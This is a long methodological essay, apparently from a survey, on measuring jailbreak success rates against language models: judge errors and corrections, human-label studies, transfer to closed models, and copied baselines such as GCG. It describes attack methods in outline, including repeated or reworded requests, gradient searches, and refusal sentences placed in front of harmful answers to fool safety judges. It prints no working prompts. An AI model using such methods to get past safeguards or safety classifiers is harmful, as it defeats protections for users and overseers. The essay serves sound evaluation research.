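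Some of the differences in the table may also come from how each judge handled several responses to one request. Phrase matching counted a success if any response passed. For the classifier, a separate scoring model chose which response to judge, while the Qwen3 judge scored every response and kept the highest score. Qwen3-30B also wrote the prompts for the persuasion attack, which ranked first under the Qwen3 judge, so that ranking calls for some caution.

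### How judge errors change a success rate

Two rates are enough to show how a judge distorts a one-shot success rate. The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it marks as successes.

As before, α is the true probability of success. In 1,000 responses, about 1,000 × α are real successes, and the judge correctly marks TPR × 1,000 × α of them. The other 1,000 × (1 − α) are failures, and the judge wrongly marks FPR × 1,000 × (1 − α) of those. Adding the two and dividing by 1,000 gives

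expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

A single accuracy figure is not enough to predict this result. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that are equally vulnerable, with α = 0.5, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The judge still makes one look worse, with an expected ASR of 0.60 against 0.46. These error rates produce their figures:

| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Expected ASR |
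|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 80% | 0.60 |
| System B | 0.76 | 0.16 | 80% | 0.46 |

A judge with the same error rates on both models can still distort a transfer test, because the true success rate is usually much lower on the target than on the source. Suppose the judge has a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.90 and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.10 on both models. If the true success rate is 80% on the source and 5% on the target, the measured rates will be about 74% and 14%. The measured rate is slightly too low on the source but nearly three times the true rate on the target. When the error rates are the same on both models, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR, so a gap of 75 percentage points shrinks to 60.

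If the target never complied, its measured success rate would still be 10%. Subtracting the success rate measured on plain requests might not remove this error, because targets often answer plain harmful requests with short, clear refusals, which are easier to judge than the odd replies that jailbreaks produce.

### Correcting for the errors

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

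α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For system A, this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 0.5, as it should. The correction comes from epidemiology, where it is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges, with the error rates estimated from a sample of human labels.

The correction fails when TPR and FPR are equal, a case that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) excludes. Such a judge marks the same share of successes and failures as successful, so the measured ASR does not depend on α. The correction is unstable when the two rates are close. If TPR is 0.55 and FPR is 0.45, a one-percentage-point change in the measured ASR moves the corrected rate by ten points. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the variance of the correction grows with the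 inverse square of the difference between TPR and FPR.

Low success rates on closed models are hard to measure accurately, even with a fairly good judge. Suppose the judge reports a 13.5% success rate on a closed target, the rate Yang and colleagues measured on GPT-4. The tester checks the judge against 50 responses hand-labeled as failures and finds that it marked five as successes. The estimated false positive rate is 10%, but its 95% Wilson interval runs from about 4% to 21%. If the true positive rate is 0.90, the lower bound gives a corrected success rate of about 11%, while the upper bound gives a negative rate, which is impossible. The tester therefore can't rule out that all the apparent successes were mistakes.

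Measuring the judge's error rates on one model and using them to correct another model's result can also bias comparisons, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns. If system A is the source and system B is the target, applying A's error rates to B's uncorrected rate of 46% gives (0.46 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 27%. B's true rate is 50%, so the correction increases the error from 4 points to 23.

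### Testing judges on new attacks, models and requests

Two studies from 2026 compared commonly used judges with human labels. The larger one, *A Coin Flip for Safety* by Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, tested how judges perform when the attack, the model or the type of request differs from those used to validate them. It compared four judges with 6,642 human labels, using 100 HarmBench requests, four open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, and five attacks, including repeated direct requests.

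On 2,746 of these responses, balanced between harmful and harmless for each model and attack, the judges did little better than guessing. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy on repeated direct requests ranged from 45% for Llama-3.1-8B to 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Changing the cut-off didn't solve the problem. AUROC measures how well a judge's scores separate harmful from harmless responses across all cut-offs, with 0.5 meaning chance and 1 meaning perfect separation. For JailJudge, another judge, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across attacks on Llama.

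Judge errors also affected which attack looked best. The Best-of-N attack sends a request many times with small random changes, up to 10,000 times in this study, and the judge could misclassify any of the responses. Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate in one comparison, but the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision, the share of reported successes that humans confirmed.

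The title overstates how often judges are wrong in an ordinary test. To save effort, Schwinn and colleagues asked people to label only responses that a version of StrongREJECT had already marked as harmful. This left out most ordinary refusals, which judges usually get right. If a judge labelled 900 clear refusals correctly and guessed on 100 difficult responses, its accuracy over all 1,000 would be about 95%. But nearly all the successes it reported would come from the difficult responses, so its ASR could still be badly wrong.

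Because the study included only responses that StrongREJECT flagged, it can't show how often StrongREJECT missed harmful answers. For the same reason, a tester can't use the measured error rates in the correction formula for a full set of responses.

The human labels seem fairly reliable. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves, and hired labellers, who had to pass a short quiz, labelled the other 4,272. A check of 90 assignments found 95% agreement on whether responses were harmful. People judged 1,437 of the 6,642 responses harmful, about 22%, though the paper gives that percentage for the harmless responses, apparently by mistake. StrongREJECT had flagged all 6,642, so most of its reported successes were false alarms. Under the labelling rules, harmful answers still counted if they contained technical errors, so strictness about accuracy can't explain the false alarms.

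The 6,642 labels are weaker evidence than they appear, because all the responses come from 100 requests and many reply to the same one. The balanced set averages about 137 responses for each of the 20 combinations of attack and model, so the accuracy for a single combination is uncertain by at least eight percentage points either way. The overall finding of poor accuracy on difficult cases is therefore much better supported than any ranking of attacks or models by how hard their responses are to judge.

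### Different judges, opposite errors

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) uses a smaller but broader set: the 596 responses that HarmBench collected to validate its classifier, each labeled by three people. These include responses that judges would mark as harmless, so they can reveal missed successes as well as false alarms. The paper compares the HarmBench classifier with three small open language models given a short set of instructions. The last column below gives the success rate each judge would produce, calculated from its precision and recall.

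| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | | | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by precision, as Schwinn and colleagues did. This works well for the HarmBench classifier, lowering its reported rate from 53% to 44%. But it can't account for successes the judge missed, and it moves Qwen2.5-7B's rate slightly further from the human figure, as Gao acknowledges for this kind of judge. A full correction also divides by recall, which requires human labels for some of the responses the judge rejected.

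Gao then added harmless text around harmful answers that each judge had caught. When a single refusal sentence was placed in front, the three language models changed between 39% and 88% of their verdicts to harmless, while the HarmBench classifier changed only 0.4%. But a gradient-based search with access to the classifier's weights changed 21 of 30 verdicts. Two people read 80 of the altered responses and, after settling five disagreements, agreed that all 80 were still harmful. In two of those disagreements, the refusal sentence had also misled one of the labellers.

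The rates of changed verdicts for Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B are rough estimates, because the two models had caught only 16 and 47 harmful answers, respectively. Gao didn't tune the instructions or test a large commercial model as a judge, so the low recall may be weak evidence of how better models or prompts would perform. The set may also make the HarmBench classifier look better than it is, because the classifier's makers assembled the set to validate it.

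The classifier was 90% accurate in Gao's study but close to chance in Schwinn and colleagues' study. These results are compatible because Gao's set includes many easy cases, while Schwinn and colleagues kept mostly hard ones. A tester can't assume either figure will hold for a new closed model, and neither study tested one. Schwinn and colleagues left closed models out partly because providers change or withdraw them and partly because sending harmful text to be judged often got accounts suspended.

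### Judging the target's own answers

A tester who has validated a judge on the source model still has to check it on the target, because closed models can respond in ways the source does not. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that both a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge often misclassified Claude 2.1's unusual safe answers as harmful compliance, but rarely made this error with other models. In the same work, one attack scored 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a ChatGPT judge, so the choice of judge changed which model looked safer.

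Gao's refusal sentences suggest that judge errors can also differ between the source and target models. If the target often apologises before complying and the source doesn't, a judge that treats apologies as refusals will miss more successes on the target, making the attack appear to transfer worse than it did.

Many transfer tests are small enough for people to read every response from the closed model. One person could label 200 responses in about seven hours, at two minutes each. At $27.50 an hour, a rate that Ran and colleagues quote from one study, this would cost about $180, or $550 for three labellers. The labellers shouldn't know which attack produced each response, because expecting one attack to do better could bias their labels.

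For a larger test, the tester can label random samples of the target's responses, one from those the judge labeled successes and one from those it labeled failures. Suppose the judge labels 300 of 2,000 responses as successes. People confirm 80 of 100 sampled successes, which implies about 240 real ones. They also find two real successes among 100 sampled failures, which implies another 34 among the 1,700. The estimated true rate is 274 out of 2,000, or 13.7%, compared with the judge's 15%. Sampling the failures matters because when the judge labels most responses as failures, even a small share of missed successes adds up.

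The judge can also change during a study if it is a closed model. Souly and colleagues warn that results from a hosted judge may be impossible to reproduce once its provider updates it, and offer a small open version of StrongREJECT as an alternative. A tester who prefers a hosted judge can save the target's responses and have the judge relabel a fixed sample of them before each new round. Because the responses are the same, different labels mean the judge has changed, whereas a drop in the ASR alone could come from the judge or the target.

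Another risk is bias when the judge and the target come from the same company. Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that language models can favour their own outputs. The tester would need human labels to find out whether this affects judgments about harm, and in which direction.

### Choosing prompts with the final judge

Testers often use a judge on the source model to decide which prompts to keep. If the same judge later scores the target, its mistakes can affect both steps. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 prompts on the source and 20 of them really work. With a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05, the judge will keep about 18 of the 20, along with 49 prompts that failed. Of the 67 prompts that go to the target, 27% worked on the source.

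The judge's false positives can distort a conditional transfer rate in either direction. If half of the 18 real jailbreaks work on the target and none of the 49 false positives do, the true rate among the 67 selected prompts is 13%, although half of the real jailbreaks transferred. But if the false positives produce replies on the target similar to those the judge misclassified before, it may count them as successes again. The measured transfer rate will then be too high because it includes the judge's repeated mistakes.

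Using the final judge to choose which responses to count can inflate the success rate, by an amount that varies. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the Generation Exploitation experiment, choosing responses with a separate scoring model gave only a modestly lower success rate than choosing them with the final judge. However, the scorer and the judge had the same kind of training, so they may make many of the same mistakes. The risk is greater when an attack searches directly for a high judge score, as one of the five attacks that Schwinn and colleagues studied does.

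A tester can use one judge for the search and another for the final score, but the second judge may make the same mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. On responses that three of the judges had mislabelled, the remaining judge's accuracy was as low as 17%, far lower than it would be if the judges' errors were independent. Using a different automated judge is still better than reusing the one from the search, but human labels on the target's responses are a much stronger check.

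## Comparing with a figure copied from another paper

A paper that introduces a new attack usually compares it with older ones, known as baselines. The researchers can rerun an older attack or copy its success rate from the paper that reported it. Copying is faster, and it may look like the only option when nobody has released the older attack's code. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) point out in *JailbreakBench* that many papers withhold their prompts, depend on closed-source code, or test commercial services that later change.

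*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the problem. One paper reports a success rate of 82.2% for an attack called QueryAttack, and another reports 88.0% for one called Past-Tense. Both papers used GPT-4 as the judge, but they followed different protocols. The first tested GPT-4 with requests from AdvBench, and the second tested GPT-4o with requests from JailbreakBench. The gap of about six points therefore doesn't show which attack is better.

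### Four kinds of baseline

The table lists four ways to get a baseline, from the strongest evidence to the weakest.

| Baseline | What the tester does | What stays uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompts, sent again | Sends the older attack's published prompts and the new prompts to the same snapshot in the same period, with one judge for all the responses | How much searching went into each set of prompts, and whether the provider has since trained against the published ones |
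| Re-run code | Makes fresh prompts with the authors' code, then tests them in the same way | Whether the tester's settings suit the older attack as well as its authors' settings did |
| Reimplementation | Rebuilds the older attack from its paper, then tests it in the same way | The settings, and whether the rebuilt program is really the same attack |
| Reported figure | Copies the published rate | Potentially everything: requests, source, target, filters, attempts, judge and date |

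Resending the old prompts is the best way to compare two sets of prompts, but it can be unfair to the older method. Chao and colleagues suggest that developers could use published jailbreak prompts as training data for defences. If a provider has done this, the old prompts may fail while fresh prompts from the same method still work. A tester with access to the method's code can try both the old prompts and fresh ones.

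Running two attacks' official code as supplied can still produce rates that aren't comparable because, as Fang and colleagues note, each attack's code comes with its own prompts, test procedure and judge. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found in *HarmBench* that changing only the length of the target's replies could change a success rate by up to 30% when the judge looked for set phrases. The tester should take only the prompts from each program and put them all through one procedure.

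A reimplementation can also go wrong where the paper is vague. According to Fang and colleagues, papers often leave out default settings, exact prompt formatting, and retry rules, all of which the code would show.

### One attack with rates from 2% to 47%

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the gradient-based search that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, is one of the most common baselines. Mazeika and colleagues list ten papers on automated attacks and find at least nine different evaluation set-ups among them. One method, evidently GCG, appears in six of them under five different set-ups.

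The next table shows GCG's published transfer rates on closed models. Lin and colleagues ran GCG as a baseline for their own attacks, as did Yang and colleagues, who used a slightly improved version.

| Who ran GCG | Source | Target | Requests | Prompts | Judge | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Vicuna | GPT-4 (0314) | 388 | Better of two | Reasonable attempt to comply, with human judgement if needed | 34.5% |
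| Zou and colleagues | Vicuna and Guanaco | GPT-4 (0314) | 388 | One | Same | 29.1% |
| Zou and colleagues | Vicuna and Guanaco | GPT-4 (0314) | 388 | Three joined into one | Same | 24.2% |
| Zou and colleagues | Vicuna and Guanaco | GPT-4 (0314) | 388 | Any of four | Same | 46.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4-1106-Preview | 200, HarmBench | One, average of three runs | HarmBench classifier | 5.8% |
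| Yang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | GPT-4-1106-Preview | 200, HarmBench | One, average of three runs | HarmBench classifier | 6.7% |
| Lin and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | o4-mini, undated | AdvBench, number not stated | Not stated | GPT-4 | 2.0% |
| Lin and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash, undated | AdvBench, number not stated | Not stated | GPT-4 | 2.7% |

The original GCG paper alone contains five success rates for GPT-4, counting both the 53.6% in its text and the 46.9% its results table gives for the same result. Researchers whose new attack reached 20% could accurately cite either 5.8% or 46.9% as GCG's rate for comparison.

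The two papers' rates are clearly not on the same scale. In the original test, GPT-4 answered 8.0% of the plain requests with no attack, which is more than the 5.8% that Yang and colleagues later measured with GCG. Comparing these figures directly would imply that GCG makes GPT-4 less likely to answer.

### Which differences could explain the spread

The success rate depends heavily on how many prompts are tried for each request. With the same target, requests and judge, Zou and colleagues got 24.2% with one long prompt and 46.9% when success with any of four prompts counted.

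The source model can matter even more. On an early Claude model, the better of two prompts prepared on Vicuna succeeded on 2.6% of requests, while a prompt prepared on Vicuna and Guanaco succeeded on 37.6%. Yang and colleagues found almost no difference on GPT-4 between their two source models, but both were Llama models. Zou and colleagues suggested that Vicuna helped because its makers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs. If so, neither Llama model would have had that advantage.

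The choice of requests alone could explain most of the drop. When Yang and colleagues tried GCG on GPT-4 with their two other collections of requests, it succeeded on 28.1% of one and 2.3% of the other. The higher rate is close to the 29.1% that Zou and colleagues got from a single prompt, even though Yang and colleagues tested a newer GPT-4 snapshot.

Results for GPT-3.5 provide a rough check on whether GPT-4 became harder to attack. Zou and colleagues reported 34.3% and 47.4% on an early GPT-3.5 snapshot, using the same prompts as for the first two rows of the table. Yang and colleagues reported 46.8% and 57.3% on a later one. GCG's rate on GPT-3.5 went up slightly between the two papers, while its rate on GPT-4 fell from around 30% to around 6%. If the later paper's requests and judge were simply stricter, both rates should have fallen. This suggests that the newer GPT-4 was harder to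 attack, but the 28.1% result is evidence against that, and the HarmBench requests may include many that GPT-4 in particular refuses. Neither paper sent the same prompts to both GPT-4 snapshots, so the effect of the change in snapshot can't be separated from the effects of the other differences between the papers.

The 2.0% figure is for o4-mini, a different kind of model that reasons before it answers, and it may also reflect a different way of counting. Lin and colleagues write that they reused the successful prompts from Qwen3-8B, where GCG had succeeded on 21.3% of requests. They don't state the number of requests, but every rate in their transfer table fits a total of 150, which could be 150 requests or 50 requests tested three times. If the total is 150, GCG succeeded 32 times on Qwen3-8B and three times on o4-mini.

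If only the 32 successful prompts went to o4-mini, GCG's rate there could not have exceeded 21.3%, and its conditional transfer rate would be 3 out of 32, or about 9%. The paper's own attack, AGR, succeeded on 96.0% of requests on the source model and 64.0% on o4-mini, so its conditional rate would be about 67%. AGR's rate is about 32 times GCG's in the published figures, but only about 7 times GCG's in the conditional ones. Part of the published gap would then come from GCG's poor performance on Qwen3-8B.

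GCG's published success rates differ even when the target model is the same. Three groups ran the search directly on Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model whose weights don't change. Zou and colleagues reported 84% for one shared prompt on 100 new requests, and 56% when each of 100 requests had its own prompt. Yang and colleagues reported 50.8%, and Mazeika and colleagues 31.8%. Differences in set-up can therefore change the success rate by more than 50 percentage points.

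### Taking a figure from a benchmark

A tester who wants to copy a GCG figure may do better to take it from a benchmark than from a rival's paper. HarmBench and JailbreakBench both include GCG, but their figures are produced differently.

Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attacks themselves on 33 models, nine of them closed. They tested three versions of GCG, including one for transfer. The target model writes one reply of up to 512 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token, and a classifier judges whether the reply is an attempt at the requested task. Flawed attempts, such as code that doesn't run, also count as successes.

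HarmBench defines the success rate for a request as the share of that request's prompts that succeed, whereas the 46.9% on GPT-4 is the share of requests for which at least one prompt succeeds. The two methods would give different figures even with the same responses and judge.

JailbreakBench specifies 100 requests, the settings for querying a model and a recommended judge, but whoever submits a result chooses the attack program. Its public archive stores the prompts, responses, labels and number of queries for each attack.

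A copied benchmark figure is much more useful if the tester also copies the conditions under which it was measured. If the target is an open model and the tester uses the same requests, judge and reply length, the attack's settings are almost the only thing that could still differ. With a closed target, the model snapshot, the filters and the test date could differ too.

It also helps to know who ran the baseline. HarmBench lists two of GCG's inventors, Andy Zou and Zifan Wang, as authors, so the team presumably knew how to run GCG well. JailbreakBench lists all six inventors of PAIR, another attack in its archive. They know how to run PAIR well, but they also have an interest in how it compares, which is a reason to check the archived prompts rather than dismiss them.

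### How much of a gap could be chance

Suppose a paper reports that an older attack succeeded on 20 of 50 requests, and a new attack succeeds on 27 of 50. The rates are 40% and 54%, a gap of 14 percentage points. For two independent tests with rates r₁ and r₂ on n₁ and n₂ requests, an approximate 95% interval for the gap is

(r₂ − r₁) ± 1.96 × √[r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + r₂(1 − r₂)/n₂].

This gives 14 ± 19 points, or −5 to 33. The new attack could be far better than the old one or slightly worse. If the two rates stayed the same, each attack would have to be tested on about 96 requests for the interval to exclude zero. A test would need nearly 200 requests per attack to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size.

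A comparison can be imprecise even when the copied figure comes from a large study. If the older attack's 40% came from 520 requests, the interval for the difference would still be about ±14 points, because the new attack's 50 requests cause most of the uncertainty.

The interval also accounts only for sampling error. With 5,000 requests for each attack, it would shrink to about ±2 points. But if the older attack was tested on an easier model and would score only 30% on the new one, the true gap would be about 24 points, well outside that interval.

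### Why the individual results matter

If both attacks face the same 50 requests, the tester can compare them request by request, as with method A and the plain requests earlier. Let b be the number of requests on which only the new attack succeeded, and c the number on which only the old one did. The gap is (b − c)/n, and its approximate 95% interval is

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n.

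Totals of 20 and 27 can come from very different values of b and c. The last column below gives the chance of a split at least as uneven as b to c if the two attacks were equally good.

| Both succeeded | Only new (b) | Only old (c) | Interval for the gap | Chance of such a split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 0 | 4 to 24 points | 1.6% |
| 11 | 16 | 9 | −5 to 33 points | 23% |
| 0 | 27 | 20 | −13 to 41 points | 38% |

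In the first row, the new attack succeeded wherever the old one did and on seven more requests, which is fairly good evidence that it is better. In the last row, the attacks succeeded on entirely different requests, so the same 14-point gap is very weak evidence. Two attacks often succeed on the same easy requests, so pairing the results by request usually makes a comparison more precise.

This can't be done with a copied total, because nobody can recover b and c from 20 and 27. Often the two tests also used different requests. JailbreakBench's archive, however, keeps a label for each request, so a tester who uses its 100 requests can pair new results with archived ones. The archived responses may still come from an older target, but the tester can fix that by sending the archived prompts to the current target, which usually costs little.

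### Errors that favour the old attack or the new one

A copied figure can make an older attack look too strong. The figure may be the best result from several settings, as GCG's 46.9% was, measured on a target with weaker safeguards or on easier requests. A new attack that scores lower might then be better than it looks.

The copied figure can also be too low. The older attack may have had fewer attempts or a poorly matched source model, or its authors may have improved it since. A newer target also isn't always harder to attack. In the *JailBound* results, prompts transferred better to Gemini 3 Pro than to Gemini 2.5 Pro, so an attack's old rate on the earlier model might understate its rate on the later one.

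Measuring the baseline again removes many of these problems but adds another, because the people running the old attack usually want their new one to do better. Even if they are honest, they may spend weeks tuning their own attack and run the old one only once, with its default settings.

GCG's default settings may not be the best ones for transfer. Zou and colleagues ran 500 search steps, but in one search, transfer to closed models rose during the first half and then began to fall, probably because the prompt was overfitting to its source models. A researcher who uses GCG as a baseline, runs all 500 steps and keeps the last prompt would be following the published procedure but could still understate how well GCG transfers.

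Yang and colleagues took some care to avoid this. They gave GCG a different target opening for each source model, and used 100-token prompts for both methods after finding that 20 and 50 tokens worked less well for either. But GCG's success rate on its own source, Llama-3, averaged 31.5% with a standard deviation of 27.6 points over three runs, so at least one run must have differed greatly from the others. Choosing the best of several runs on the source would probably have improved GCG's results.

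Lin and colleagues say much less about how they ran GCG. They don't give its prompt length or number of steps, so a reader can't tell whether the 21.3% on Qwen3-8B reflects a resistant model or a badly tuned search. They checked their judge, GPT-4, against human labels on 100 responses and found 96% accuracy, so judge error alone probably doesn't explain most of the gap between 2.0% and 64.0%.

### A precedent from image attacks

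Researchers studying image classifiers faced the same problem. In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) addressed it with TA-Bench, a single program that implements more than 30 transfer attacks and tests them on 25 models. They used 5,000 images that every target classified correctly before the attack, and measured the targets' accuracy on the altered images, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

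For many of the attacks, they chose the settings for each source model using 500 images that were not in the test set. This gave older attacks a chance to perform well without tuning them on the test images. They then repeated the test on 15 models they had not used for tuning, and most of their conclusions held.

In earlier comparisons, three attacks appeared better than simple searches because they used more computation. One of them, VT, calculated 20 gradients at every step, while the simple searches calculated one. When Li and colleagues gave simple searches the same number of gradients and the same kinds of random image changes, the searches did better than all three attacks.

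Other advantages depended on the underlying search procedure. Adding an attack called NAA to a basic search cut the targets' average accuracy from 91.6% to 72.7%. NAA gave no benefit with a stronger search, where accuracy was 42.4% without it and 42.6% with it. RFA, which retrains the source model, beat a competing method called LGV by 27 points with the basic search but lost to it by 11 points with the stronger one.

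The NAA result shows that an attack's lead over a shared baseline can depend on the set-up just as much as its raw success rate does. If one paper reports that its attack beats GCG by 20 points and another reports a lead of 30, a reader can't conclude from those leads alone that the second attack is better.

Using a common program doesn't remove every source of bias. The same researchers had designed the strongest of the four attacks that retrain the source model. They published the code and settings, so others can check the result, but an independent team's ranking would be more convincing.

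A benchmark like TA-Bench would also be harder to build for closed chatbots. TA-Bench's models are free to download and don't change, so anyone can add an attack years later and compare it with the old results. Adding an attack to a closed-model benchmark may mean measuring all the others again, because the model has changed since they were last measured.

### The case for copying

The simplest defence of copying a figure is that it saves computing time. Mazeika and colleagues measured about 20 minutes for GCG to produce one prompt for a small open model on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that rate, separate prompts for 200 requests would take about 67 hours. Lin and colleagues measured 1.8 hours per successful attack for GCG and 10.8 seconds for AGR, not counting about 15 hours to train AGR. A research group with one processor might reasonably prefer to use it for its own experiments.

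But this argument applies much less to testing the prompts than to making them. If the older attack's prompts are public, sending 200 of them to a closed model is quick. A group that can't run six baselines could also run two properly and leave out the rest.

A better defence of copying the figure is that the original authors know their method, so they may have tuned it better than a rival would in a re-run. This defence is strongest when both results come from the same target and test conditions. When these differ, the copied figure shows how a well-tuned attack performed in another setting, and the comparison is still unfair if that target was easier to attack.

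Copying may also be unavoidable, because providers withdraw old model snapshots and some authors withhold code or prompts to prevent misuse. The published figure may then be the only available evidence about the older attack. Even so, results from a new attack on a current model cannot be compared directly with that figure.

### How to present a copied figure

Chouldechova and colleagues were careful when they compared their own 83% for repeated plain requests with the reported 88% for the best jailbreak. They warned that the judges differed and concluded only that sophisticated jailbreaks "may perform similarly" to repeating the plain request.

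They add that mismatches between two success rates often can't be corrected afterwards without very detailed records. The warning should therefore appear next to the number and name each known difference. A label for GCG could read: "29.1%, reported by Zou and colleagues in 2023 for GPT-4 (0314), 388 requests, one prompt; not measured again." If the older attack's code was unavailable, the label should give that as the reason for copying the figure.

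The copied figure should also stay out of any ranking or average. Putting it in the same column as measured rates, with the highest number in bold, may lead readers to compare them even though the figure is labelled as not comparable. It works better in a separate row or in a sentence in the text.

Presented this way, the figure can still give useful context by showing that a particular model had a weakness at a particular time, provided the original judge was sound. It can also help a tester check a re-run. If GCG scores 2% in a new test of the original target, with the original sources and requests, something has probably gone wrong with the program, the judge or the service.

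A copied figure can occasionally support a claim that the new attack is better, for example when the older attack had more attempts and still scored lower. The two evaluations must use the same requests and comparable judges, and every remaining difference must favour the older attack. The target must also be unchanged, unless there is good evidence that the newer version is harder to attack.

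## Rebuilding an attack whose code is unreleased, and what authors can share instead

A tester who can't get an older attack's code, and doesn't want to rely on its published success rate, can rebuild the attack from its paper, but has to guess whatever the paper leaves out. A wrong guess can change the success rate by tens of percentage points. In a transfer test, if the authors share their finished prompts and the target's responses, other researchers can check much of the result without rebuilding the attack.

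### What papers leave out

A paper can explain the idea behind an attack clearly and still omit details that affect how often it works.

| Missing detail | Effect of a wrong guess |
|---|---|
| Default settings, such as the number of candidate prompts at each search step | A smaller search may produce weaker prompts |
| Retry rules | More tries per request give a higher rate |
| Message format, including standing instructions and the limit on reply length | The target may refuse more often, or run out of space before it answers |
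| Stopping rule | The search may end on a different prompt |
| The judge's instructions and cut-off | Different responses count as successes |
| Treatment of failed calls and unreadable verdicts | The rate may cover fewer requests |

In *Accelerating Suffix-Based Jailbreak Evaluation with Prefix-Shared KV Cache*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt six attacks that add text to the end of a request, to test a faster way of running them. One was GCG, the gradient-based search by Zou and colleagues. On Llama-3-8B, GCG succeeded on 50% of requests with 16 candidates per step, 54% with 32 and 62% with 64. Another attack, GCQ, stayed at 26% at all three settings. Chance may explain some of GCG's rise, since its success rate had a standard deviation of up to 9.5 percentage points between runs with the same settings.

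Two papers can both report results for "GCG" after running searches of very different sizes. Wang and colleagues used 64 candidates per step for 500 steps. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* used 512 candidates per step for 250 steps, or four times as many candidates in total.

Retry rules can matter even more. Past-Tense, an attack that rewords the request, allows 20 rewordings by default and stops at the first success. If each rewording had a 10% chance of working, independently of the others, about 88% of requests would succeed within 20 tries. A tester who missed the retry rule and tried one rewording per request would get about 10%. The stopping rule also makes the judge part of the attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out that a judge that ends the search can affect which responses a second judge later scores.

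The thesis behind the same paper gives StrongREJECT's formula without the step that rescales the ratings, so a judge rebuilt from the thesis would count every response that isn't a refusal as a success.

Rules about failed calls are easy to overlook because they change the denominator of the success rate. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) tested defences for diffusion language models, which fill in a masked reply over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. They excluded invalid replies and inconclusive verdicts. One of their success rates is 1.03%, in a test that apparently started with 180 requests. With at most 180 requests, only one success in 97 gives this figure, so the rule seems to have removed 83 requests. Hazimeh and colleagues state the rule, but a tester working from a paper that omitted it wouldn't know to apply it.

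### Thirty attacks rebuilt by language models

Fang and colleagues tested rebuilding on a larger scale. Their system, Jailbreak Foundry (first released in February 2026 and revised in July), uses language models to turn papers into working attack programs. They rebuilt 30 attacks, 22 with help from the official code and eight from the paper alone.

Three models divide the work. A planner, Gemini 3 Pro, reads the paper and its appendices and writes a detailed plan, including the attack's prompts, settings and order of steps. If official code exists, the planner uses it to settle anything the paper leaves unclear. A coder, Claude Sonnet 4.5, writes a program from the plan. An auditor, GPT-5.1 Codex, then compares the program with the plan line by line, without running it, and sends back a list of faults. The coder and auditor repeat this until the auditor finds no faults or they reach a limit.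 Building an attack took 28 minutes on average.

Fang and colleagues then ran each program under the conditions in its paper, as far as they could, and subtracted the published success rate from their own. The average gap was only +0.26 percentage points because results above and below the published rates cancelled out. Individual gaps ranged from −16 to +20 points, and their average size, ignoring the sign, was 5.7 points.

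The coder and auditor work from the plan and don't read the paper, so if the planner misunderstands the attack, the program can pass the audit and still be wrong. Fang and colleagues tested this by replacing the planner with another model, Kimi K2.5. The success rate of GTA, a complex attack that holds a conversation with the target, fell from 100% to 46%, even though its official code was available. With no planner, the rate was 94%. A rebuilt attack may therefore have a low success rate only because whoever rebuilt it misread the paper.

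### With and without the official code

The next table shows the two groups of attacks separately. Its figures are calculated from the published and rebuilt rates that Fang and colleagues list for each attack.

| | With official code | From the paper alone |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | 22 | 8 |
| Average published rate | 81.8% | 90.0% |
| Average rebuilt rate | 83.8% | 85.6% |
| Average gap | +2.0 points | −4.5 points |
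| Average size of gap, ignoring sign | 6.2 points | 5.2 points |

Three of the gaps printed in their results, those for TrojFill, QueryAttack and RTS-Attack, don't match the rates beside them. TrojFill's rate fell from 97.0% to 87.5%, a gap of −9.5 points, but the printed gap is −6.3. Recalculating all 30 gaps leaves the average at +0.26 but raises the average absolute gap from 5.7 to 5.9.

Six of the eight attacks rebuilt from text fell short of their published rates, which suggests that the missing code mattered. These attacks also had higher published rates than the attacks with code, so they had less room to exceed them. The four attacks that exceeded their published rates by the most all had code, and all had published rates of 76% or less. Among attacks with published rates above 85%, those with code averaged 1.1 points below their published rates and those without averaged 5.4 points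 below. This reduces the difference between the groups from 6.4 points to 4.3.

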